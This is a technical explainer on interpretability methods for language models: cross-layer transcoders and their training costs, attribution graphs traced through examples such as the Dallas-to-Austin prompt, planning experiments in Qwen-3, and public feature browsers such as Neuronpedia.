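ŷ_l = W_dec,1→l z_1 + W_dec,2→l z_2 + … + W_dec,l→l z_l

Each layer has one encoder, a decoder for that layer, and a separate decoder for each later layer. The prediction for layer 3 is the sum of three terms, one each from the latents of layers 1, 2 and 3.

In the Paris example, one CLT latent can replace two. It reads the Paris direction at layer 5 and has the decoder vectors (0, 1.2) for layer 5 and (0, 0.8) for layer 6. At an activation of 1.5, it contributes (0, 1.8) to the layer 5 prediction and (0, 1.2) to the layer 6 prediction, or (0, 3) in total. The Copenhagen chain likewise collapsed into latents that all read at layer 1.

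Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · z_i)

The sum runs over all latents in all layers, and ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of latent i's decoder vectors joined end to end. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty approximates the number of active latents. Including the decoder length serves the same purpose as fixing the length of an SAE's decoder columns.

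The single latent is easier to follow, but it can misrepresent the order of events. If layer 6 responds to layer 5's output, a latent that writes directly to both layers omits that dependence. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

### What the extra decoders cost

For a model with L layers, a set of single-layer transcoders has L encoders and L decoders. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also has L encoders but has L(L+1)/2 decoders, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

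In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. With 65,536 latents per layer, each encoder or decoder matrix has about 134 million parameters. Single-layer transcoders of this width would need 32 such matrices, or 4.3 billion parameters. The CLT needs 16 encoders and 136 decoders, or about 20 billion parameters, compared with about one billion in the model whose parts it imitates.

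Computation grows in the same way if every decoder processes its full list of latents. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take 3,844 hours. But they found that CLTs matched or outperformed single-layer transcoders given equal training compute, depending on the measure, because a CLT needs far fewer latents to reach a given level of performance.

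Most of the computation can be skipped because an inactive latent adds zero to every prediction. Sparse kernels are GPU routines that fetch only the decoder vectors of the active latents. McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a variant of these kernels to reduce the growth in computation from roughly quadratic to roughly linear in the number of layers. Sparse kernels don't reduce the parameter count, so the team also split the decoder weights across many devices.

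They saved more time by building multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones they had already trained. Joining the single-layer dictionaries directly filled the new one with near-duplicates, so the team went through the layers in order and, each time they selected a latent, excluded the most similar latents in later layers. They measured similarity as the dot product of the earlier latent's writing direction and the later latent's reading direction. For example, selecting a layer 7 latent that writes the Paris direction rules out the layer 13 latent that reads it most strongly.

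The combined dictionary starts with more active latents than the team wanted, so they started with a high L0 target and lowered it over 50,000 training steps. In a crosscoder trained this way, the decoder vectors stayed fairly similar to their starting values. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer features are good approximations of those needed in a multi-layer model. It may also mean that training settled on a solution near its starting point when a different one would have worked as well.

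Even with these savings, they trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes, but only on four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Adding skip paths from each layer's MLP input to the same layer's output lowered the FVU of the CLTs, as it had for single-layer transcoders.

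CLT-Forge is an open-source library that makes similar methods available to academic groups. It divides the latents among GPUs and adds up the GPUs' partial predictions. It also switches to sparse decoding when few enough latents are active, about 100 for a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream. Training needs the MLP inputs and outputs of every layer, which take up about 20 terabytes for 300 million tokens of Llama 3.2 1B. To save space, the library can store each number in 8 bits and compress the files. This makes them up to 3.6 times smaller but introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

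With these measures, Draye and colleagues trained the CLT for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s (136 GPU-hours). Their CLTs for this model and GPT-2 explained roughly 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs, similar to earlier implementations.

### One budget for all layers

A CLT also has to divide its active latents among the layers. With JumpReLU, training determines the division, but the experimenter can't set the total exactly. Ordinary TopK fixes the total by giving every layer the same number, although some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, a paper from ByteDance's Seed research group, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get both a flexible division and an exact total by pooling the latents of all layers for each token and keeping the highest-scoring ones.

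Suppose the latents at one layer score 9, 7, 6 and 1, and those at another score 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. Keeping the top two per layer selects 9, 7, 3 and 2. Keeping the top four across both layers selects 9, 7, 6 and 3, which replaces the latent that scores 2 with one that scores 6. The first layer then keeps three latents and the second keeps one.

The score is the latent's activation multiplied by the joint length of its decoder vectors, so it estimates how much the latent would write to all layers together. For example, a latent with an activation of 2 might write to two layers through decoder vectors of lengths 3 and 4. Their joint length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the latent scores 10. A latent in the final layer can write only to that layer. With an activation of 2.5 and a decoder vector of length 3, it scores 7.5 and ranks lower despite its higher activation. The score only determines which latents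 stay active, and those latents keep their original activations.

Zhuo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Every CLT had 32,768 latents per layer and was trained on 3.2 billion tokens. The TopK versions allowed 360 active latents per token, an average of ten per layer. A latent counted as dead if it had not been active in about 8.2 million tokens.

| Method | Active latents (L0) | FVU | Dead latents |
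|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, in use | 289 | 29.04% | – |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, during training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% |

Pooling lowers FVU only slightly, from 27.64% to 27.07%. In further runs, Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU is proportional to k^−0.13, where k is the average number of active latents per layer. By that rule, achieving the same reduction without pooling would take about 17% more active latents than the fixed ten per layer. FVU is also proportional to m^−0.16, where m is the number of latents per layer. Doubling the dictionary therefore lowers FVU by about 11%, and halving FVU this way would take a dictionary about 76 times as large, if the rule held that far.

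The gap to JumpReLU is larger, but it depends on how well Zhuo and colleagues tuned JumpReLU. Their version missed its target of 360 active latents, and two-fifths of its latents were dead. By the same scaling rule, a Cross-Layer TopK dictionary with 41% fewer latents would have an FVU of about 29.5%, so dead latents could account for roughly half the gap. The researchers used the sparsity penalty from Gemma Scope 2, which weakens as L0 approaches the target, and did not test the tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues had found modestly better than the alternatives they tried.

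Cross-Layer BatchTopK pools latents across layers and across a whole batch of tokens. It did best during training but lost its advantage at inference, when there is no batch to rank. The researchers then had to give each latent a fixed threshold, estimated from the training batches in which it had been active. Because rare latents tend to be active in bursts, those batches had unusually strong activations. The thresholds were therefore too high, and L0 dropped from 360 to 289.

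The fixed budget also made training faster. On 128 GPUs, a step took 0.355 seconds instead of 1.025, a speedup of 2.9 times. Dividing the decoder among the GPUs by output entry instead of by latent gave a speedup of 1.9 times by itself, and sparse decoding accounted for the rest. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested dividing the decoder this way but had not done it.

### Which layers are hard to reconstruct

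Per-Layer TopK gives each layer of Qwen3-8B-Base ten latents, so its errors show which layers are harder to reconstruct. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 5–12% in the first few layers, rose above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and was below 4% in layer 36.

Cross-Layer TopK gave the middle layers more latents. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 latents per token, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16, while layer 36 received 0.90. Across layers 5 to 27, layers with higher FVU under the equal budget tended to receive more latents (correlation 0.85). In layers 15 to 19, the extra latents lowered FVU by 1.3 to 1.6 points. Pooling the budget lowered FVU in the first 27 layers and raised it in the last nine, by up to 2.2 points in layer 35.

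The early layers don't fit this pattern. Layer 3, for example, received 13.8 latents although it was easy to reconstruct. An early latent can write to every later layer, which makes it useful in many places and raises its score. The opposite happens in the last layers, because latents from earlier layers supply part of their predicted output.

The number of active latents at a layer of a CLT is therefore a poor measure of how much that layer's MLP does. Layer 36 of this CLT has fewer than one active latent per token on average, but the MLP there still produces an output on every token. Most of the latents that predict that output belong to earlier layers.

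### How many layers a crosscoder latent depends on

Early evidence that crosscoder latents span many layers came largely from the lengths of their decoder vectors. In *fmxcoders* (ICML 2026), Demou, Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the latents also depend on many layers. They trained acausal crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B.

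Their test sets the input from one layer to zero and records the relative change in a latent's activation, averaged over many tokens. Repeating this for each layer gives eight sensitivities, S_1 to S_8, which they combine into a measure called functional coherence:

functional coherence = (S_1 + … + S_8) / (the largest S)

Functional coherence is 1 if the latent depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. Suppose removing one layer changes the activation by 90%, removing another changes it by 30%, and removing any one of the other six changes it by 10%. The functional coherence is then (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 0.9 = 2. Applying the same formula to the lengths of the decoder vectors gives the norm coherence.

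For the standard crosscoder on Pythia 410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. The latents wrote to nearly all eight layers but effectively depended on only one or two.

The two measures describe different properties of a latent, so a gap between them is not always a fault. Every CLT latent has a functional coherence of 1 because it reads from one layer by design. If a feature persists unchanged through all eight layers, a latent can also detect it from just one of them. But the finding does show that long decoder vectors are poor evidence that a latent combines information from many layers, as latents in an acausal crosscoder can do.

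Demou and colleagues propose two causes. A standard crosscoder has separate weights for each layer, and its reconstruction loss is a sum of separate errors, so nothing ties a latent's role at one layer to its role at another. Training also does not penalize a latent for relying on a single layer.

Their remedy, the fmxcoder, changes both. It replaces the independent weights with a tensor factorisation, which computes each weight from three small matrices, one for the residual stream entry, one for the latent and one for the layer. All latents share the same layer matrices, so a correction at one layer also changes the weights at others. During training, the method also sets each layer's input to zero with 5% probability, but still requires the fmxcoder to reconstruct every layer. With eight layers, about a third of tokens lose at least one layer, and a latent that depends only on a missing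 layer can't help reconstruct the rest.

Factorisation alone left functional coherence at about 2, and adding masking roughly doubled it. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities scored 6.9 and one for verbs such as "lobbying" and "pleaded" scored 7.1, while latents for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each latent represented a meaning or a surface pattern such as punctuation. In a separate test, they measured how well latents identified properties such as a text's topic, language or sentiment. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

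| Model | F1: SAE | F1: crosscoder | F1: fmxcoder, no masking | F1: fmxcoder, masking | Latents with a meaning: crosscoder | Latents with a meaning: fmxcoder, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 160 | 2,045 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 128 | 1,324 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 399 | 1,195 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 405 | 3,319 |

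Both fmxcoders beat the standard crosscoder on every model, but the version without masking had the highest F1 scores, even though factorisation alone had not raised functional coherence. The gain on these tasks so far seems to come from the shared weights, and making latents depend on more layers lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. Reconstruction error was also slightly lower without masking. On Gemma 2 2B, the mean squared error was 3.29 for the standard crosscoder, 2.03 for the fmxcoder without masking, 2.07 for the one with masking, and 1.58 for separate SAEs.

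The masked fmxcoder had 3 to 13 times as many meaningful latents as the standard crosscoder, but these counts depend on a judge that Demou and colleagues consider unreliable at this distinction. They trained each version only once per model and did not test whether the method works across a model's full depth.

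## Tracing one prompt through the layers with attribution graphs

Once every MLP in a model has a transcoder, researchers can try to trace how the model arrived at a particular next token. They usually use an attribution graph, a diagram for a single prompt that shows which features were active, how much each contributed to later features, and which raised the score of the predicted token. Ameisen and colleagues developed the version in common use by extending Dunefsky and colleagues' calculation to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), and it also works with single-layer transcoders.

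### An exact copy for one prompt

The procedure starts by replacing the output of every MLP with the transcoders' prediction, which produces a replacement model. This model keeps the original attention and can run on any text, but it is a rough copy because an error in one layer alters the input to the next. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest CLT, which had 10 million latents, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text, which includes easier prompts, is probably higher. Still, the replacement model often predicts a different token, so it can't be used to explain how the original reached its prediction.

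For a chosen prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which matches the original exactly. They run the original model on the prompt and, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' calculation, hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed at their values from that run. They also subtract each transcoder's prediction from the MLP's true output and add the difference back as a correction. If the MLP outputs (2.0, 1.5) on some token and the transcoder predicts (1.7, 1.6), the correction is (0.3, −0.1). Each correction appears in the graph as an error node, which contributes to later features but has no inputs and no label, so a path traced back to one ends there.

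These corrections force every output score on this prompt to equal the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the transcoders follow the same steps as the MLPs.

### From contributions to a readable graph

The graph's nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. The weight of an edge between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by its virtual weight to the second, summed over all paths through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. One backward pass gives all the edges into a feature, so the compute needed to build the graph grows with the number of active features.

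About a hundred features are active on each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output over paths of any length. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its shares. If the matrix A holds all the shares, the total over all paths is

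B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output receives 6 from feature F and 2 from an error node, and F receives 3 from the token "Dallas" and −1 from a second error node. The method uses absolute values, so F supplies 6/8, or 0.75, of the output's input, and "Dallas" supplies 3/4, or 0.75, of F's. The influence of "Dallas" on the output is therefore 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The first error node has an influence of 0.25, and the second has an influence of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. Using absolute values also means that a feature that suppresses the output counts as much as one that supports it equally strongly.

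By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

The last step before testing is to group features that play the same role. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers treat the three as one group, or supernode. Without grouping, a concept may not appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They group features by hand because no automatic method they tried covered all the cases, and they acknowledge that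 the grouping is partly subjective.

### From Dallas through Texas to Austin

The prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has become a standard example because the answer depends on a state that the prompt doesn't name. Researchers at Anthropic had found an intermediate step representing Texas in their own models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-2B and published the graph. It shows 26 nodes that they selected by hand: the output "Austin", three prompt tokens and 22 features. They put 19 of the features into five groups. Layer numbers start at 0.

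| Group | Active on the token | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| capital | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| state | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |
| preposition followed by place name | "is" | 18, 19 |

A feature labelled Texas is active on "Dallas" as early as layer 4, and other Texas features are active there in later layers up to 20. The model predicts the next token from its vector for "is", the last token of the prompt, so attention has to carry the information about Texas from "Dallas" to "is". The Texas feature from layer 20 is also active on "is". It is one of three features that Hanna and colleagues left ungrouped; the others are in layers 18 and 23. The groups for "capital" and "state" suggest a second path that determines what kind of answer the prompt calls for, while the Texas path determines which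 capital the model names.

The labels alone don't establish this, because a feature labeled Texas might respond to Dallas in particular or have no effect on the answer. To test it, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. They then ran the original model on the Dallas prompt, multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4, and added the California features at 10 times their original strength. Austin's probability fell from 44.1% to 8.7%. Sacramento, which had not been among the five most likely tokens, became the most likely at 30.3%. The second most likely was "San", the first word of several Californian city names, at 11.2%.

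The intervention covered layers 16 to 21. The researchers held the MLP outputs in those layers at their recorded values plus the intended change, and let the model compute the later layers normally. Ameisen and colleagues call this constrained patching. They hold the outputs fixed because a CLT latent writes to several layers. Simply adding its decoder vector at each layer could count the same effect twice, since a later MLP may already be responding to the earlier change.

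They also point out that part of any such test succeeds almost automatically. With attention fixed, changing one feature changes the input to the next by the amount in the graph, because the edge was calculated from the same weights. The effects further along are the informative part. In the Dallas test, the model named the capital of the other state, which is good evidence that it uses the state to choose the city.

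The test is weaker evidence about how much the Texas features matter at their normal strength, because the multipliers are large and the researchers changed both groups at once. Ameisen and colleagues often had to exaggerate their interventions similarly, which they attribute to features capturing only part of a mechanism. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the results with those from an equal number of randomly chosen components. Hanna and colleagues report no such comparison for this example, although random features would be unlikely to produce Sacramento in particular.

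It is also not entirely clear which features Hanna and colleagues changed. They report using a CLT with 2.5 million latents, or about 96,000 per layer, but every latent in the published graph is numbered below 16,384. The graph therefore probably comes from narrower single-layer transcoders, so the Texas features in the table may not be the ones changed in the intervention. The prompt also differs slightly in the results chart, where it reads "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

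### How much of the computation a graph covers

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. In the earlier example with feature F, it is 0.56. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. In the example, it is 0.75, because the output and F both receive 75% of their input from non-error nodes.

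The replacement score is stricter because it falls with every step in a path. If each node receives 80% of its input from features or tokens, the completeness score is 0.8 regardless of path length, while the replacement score is 0.64 for paths of two steps and 0.41 for paths of four.

This helps to explain Anthropic's 2025 comparison of CLTs with single-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues trained both on the 18-layer model with 10 million latents each. For one example prompt, the completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the single-layer transcoders, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. For another prompt, the average path from token to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with the single-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives expected replacement scores of about 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 and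 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the measured ones. This check is rough because it combines figures from two different prompts, but it suggests that most of the CLT's advantage in the replacement score comes from shorter paths.

Across their evaluation set of 260 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from single-layer to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) improved the scores more than any other change they tried. Adding latents also helped, with diminishing returns. A CLT replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model more often than a single-layer one did.

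Zhuo and colleagues calculated both scores for the four CLTs they trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, using the same 100 prompts for each. "Per-Layer TopK" in their comparison is a CLT, not a set of single-layer transcoders.

| CLT | Active latents (L0) | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
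| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |

Cross-Layer TopK did best on both scores, but the differences in completeness are very small and the averages have no error bars. Reconstruction error predicts the ranking poorly, since JumpReLU had by far the highest FVU of the four and still came second. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents.

Pruning lowers the scores because pruned nodes count as errors. For one of Ameisen and colleagues' acronym prompts, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes that the default settings keep, and 0.58 with 27. A diagram that fits on a page therefore leaves out a good deal, even before anyone selects the most interesting nodes.

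Error nodes can dominate the graph when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

### The circuit-tracer library

Hanna and colleagues built circuit-tracer, an open-source library, so that other researchers could use the method without writing the code themselves. The user supplies a prompt and chooses a model and a set of transcoders. The library computes the graph by working back from the most likely next tokens, using either the top ten or as many as make up 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer. It then prunes the graph and opens it in an interactive display, where the user can inspect the texts that activate a feature, label the feature and group it with others.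 The user can then change the grouped features and see how this affects the model's output.

In a second example, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al". The model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original activation on every token, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The sport stayed the same, which they had expected because the graph had separate features for basketball and Spanish.

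The library came with single-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and with CLTs for the first two. Earlier open-source work on feature circuits had covered models only up to 2 billion parameters. The library loads the decoders from disk only when needed, so Gemma-2-2B fits on a GPU with 15 GB of memory. People who don't write code can make graphs for some models on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

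### Looking for planning in Qwen-3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the library to test whether a model prepares for a word before writing it. The paper studies five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using single-layer transcoders for each. It defines planning as having an internal representation of a later word that causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit it (backward planning). Being able to predict the later word from the model's activations isn't enough, since a model may not use all the information they contain.

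The simplest task is to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "an accountant", and the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct. Only the 14B model did as well on "an", and the two smallest models never chose it.

In the 14B model's graph for this prompt, features for "accountant" contribute to features that raise the score of "an". To test this path, the researchers wrote a rule that picks out the features for the planned word. They set these features to zero where a model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five where it had answered wrongly. On sentences that need "an", removing the features made "an" less likely and strengthening them made it much more likely. This also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often get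 such sentences wrong. Strengthening random features did not help. On sentences that need "a", the changes had almost no effect, probably because the models choose "a" by default.

The features for "accountant" seem to raise the score of "an" through intermediate features, as the graph suggests, and not only directly. When the researchers repeated the changes while holding all other features fixed, the effects were much weaker. Tests on "is" and "are" gave similar results, but those on the Spanish articles "el" and "la" were less successful.

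Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. The researchers had a larger Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines and asked each model to add a second. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When the researchers weakened the features for the first line's rhyme and strengthened those for a different one, the 14B model ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is evidence of forward planning. The test did not show backward planning, in which the model chooses earlier words that make the rhyme easier to reach. With the new rhyme features still strengthened, the model reached the new rhyme about as often from its original wording as from the wording it wrote after the features were changed.

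Anthropic's researchers reported both kinds of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a feature for "rabbit" shaped the line leading up to that word. The Qwen-3 models showed only traces of this, mostly in short phrases such as "in the night", and more often in the larger models. The negative result on couplets is inconclusive because the rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them.

The couplet experiments also depend on a step that attribution graphs leave out because they hold attention fixed. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line ending cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where the rhyme features are active. Separate experiments were needed to establish this.

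### Explaining where the model attends

The Dallas graph has the same gap, since it doesn't show why "is" attends to "Dallas". For some prompts, the reason for the attention is the main thing to explain. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows features for the earlier "Sally" contributing to the output, but not that the model attended to that name because the word before it was also "Aunt".

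In another example, the researchers asked the model what year the Second World War ended and offered three answers, of which (B) 1945 was correct. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. On further investigation, they found three features that seem to mark the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and interventions confirmed that these features play a crucial part.

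Features can in principle explain attention too. An attention head scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying their two vectors through a fixed matrix:

score = x_is · M x_Dallas

Each vector is approximately a sum of features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from "is" and one from "Dallas". For example, a feature for a missing place name on "is" might combine with a Texas feature on "Dallas" to raise the score. The large number of pairs makes the score hard to interpret. With a hundred active features on each token, a single head has 10,000 pairs for these two tokens alone. Ameisen and colleagues add that the relevant behaviour may be spread over several heads, so no single head explains it.

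The research group OpenMOSS has extended attribution graphs to include attention features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the group's "complete replacement models", which use transcoders for the MLPs and a second set of sparse features, called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), for attention. Each Lorsa feature in the graph has its own node, and its page on Neuronpedia shows which tokens it attends to in the texts that activate it most.

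To explain why a Lorsa feature attends from one token to another, the tool lists the features and pairs of features that contribute most to the attention score. This keeps the list short but leaves out small contributions that could matter together. Since April 2026, Neuronpedia users have been able to make such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, and the examples again include the Dallas prompt. Lin and colleagues give no replacement or completeness scores for these graphs, so their description doesn't show how much of the model's attention the new features capture.

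## How trained features become a public, searchable browser

The nodes of an attribution graph are readable because each feature has a label and a page of example texts. A newly trained transcoder consists of a few large matrices, without labels or examples. To make it searchable, someone has to run the model on a large body of text, record where each feature is active, label the features and build a website to display the results.

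### The open suites

Most browsable features come from a handful of published suites, each covering many layers of one family of models. For the broadest suite, Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained at least 12 SAEs (three locations, two widths and two values of L0) and eight transcoders (two widths and two values of L0, with and without a skip path) for each layer of a base model. The chat version of the model has a fine-tuned copy of each. Layer 12 of Gemma 3 1B therefore has many lists of features, and a feature's number identifies it only within a particular SAE or transcoder.

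*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, covers all layers of seven models. Two of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP weights on each token. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues, most of them also at Alibaba, describe Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a suite of SAEs they trained on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University made Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. Hanna and Piotrowski published the dictionaries they trained for the circuit-tracer library in *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*.

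| Suite | Models and layers | Place in the layer | Latents | L0 | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, SAEs | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, all layers | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream after the MLP | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data; chats for the chat versions |
| Gemma Scope 2, transcoders | Same | MLP input to MLP output | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 | Same |
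| Gemma Scope 2, CLTs | Gemma 3 270M and 1B, all layers | MLP inputs to MLP outputs | 256k, 512k | 50, 150 | Same |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B; all layers | Residual stream | 32k to 128k | 50, 100 | Alibaba's own pretraining data |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream; transcoders from MLP input to MLP output | 32k | – | SlimPajama |
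| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, all layers; 8B, layers 0 to 8 | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream (8B: residual stream only) | 16k, 65k | 80, 160 | FineWeb-Edu |
| circuit-tracer transcoders | Qwen3-4B, among others | MLP input to MLP output | 160k | – | The Pile |

A dash marks a missing figure. The width and training text for Llama Scope are the ones Neuronpedia lists for one SAE on layer 15. The widths and L0 values for Qwen3-Instruct SAE are from the 1.7B model. McDougall and colleagues also offer a wider choice at four layers of each Gemma 3 model, with up to a million latents for the residual stream. According to He and colleagues, their weights were to follow "in the coming months".

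Qwen-Scope and the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs contain no transcoders, so they can show what is present in a layer's vectors but not how the MLP computed it.

The training text also affects which features a dictionary can contain. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public datasets, had the models answer them, and fine-tuned the base models' dictionaries on the resulting conversations. The SAEs from He and colleagues were trained on educational web pages, although they are for chat models, so they may lack latents for things that happen mainly in conversation. The researchers did find some latents that make the models refuse requests.

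SAEs can vary in quality from layer to layer, and a website that displays every layer in the same format doesn't show this. He et al. replaced the activations of Qwen3-1.7B with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time, and measured how well the model still predicted text. In the residual stream and at the MLP outputs, the SAEs did well in the first two layers, much worse up to layer 4, and gradually better after that.

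### Neuronpedia

Most people see these features on Neuronpedia, which hosts four of the five suites. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. At first, visitors labelled neurons in an online game. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), they submitted more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers, and published the site's code in March 2025 so others could run their own copies.

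On 14 October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed about 40 models and more than five terabytes of data, and offered search over 50 million latents and other vectors. Lin had already counted more than 60 million latents, features and concepts in March 2025, when the site had only 11 models. The 50 million figure may cover only the searchable ones, or it may be out of date. On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

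### One latent from weights to web page

Neuronpedia's page for layer 7 of Qwen3-4B has 163,840 features from Hanna and Piotrowski's transcoder. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so a complete set at this width has about 5.9 million features. Latent 75 in layer 7 starts out as a reading direction, a bias and a writing direction, and the site now labels it "atomic".

The first step is to find out when the latent is active. For this suite, the site uses 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a large public text collection. Running the model and transcoder on them gives the latent's activation on about 2.1 million tokens. The latent's page, often called a dashboard, shows the passages with the strongest activations.

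The same run gives the latent's density, the share of tokens on which it is active. Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.005% for latent 6460 in layer 19, which would be about 105 of the 2.1 million tokens. A latent with a density of 20% is usually hard to describe. McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty against such latents and found that a strong version could eliminate every latent with a density above 10%.

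The sample of text also limits what a dashboard can show. A working latent that is active once in 5 million tokens could easily have no examples. This transcoder's configuration gives a context size of 8,192 tokens, but the dashboard passages are only 128 tokens long. If a latent responds to a name that last appeared several pages earlier, the examples can't show this.

The dashboard also lists the output tokens that the latent promotes and suppresses. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, computes these scores from the weights alone:

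scores = W_U d

Here d is the latent's writing direction, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each vocabulary token. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and the row of W_U for "Austin" is (0.3, 0.4), the latent's score for "Austin" is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5.

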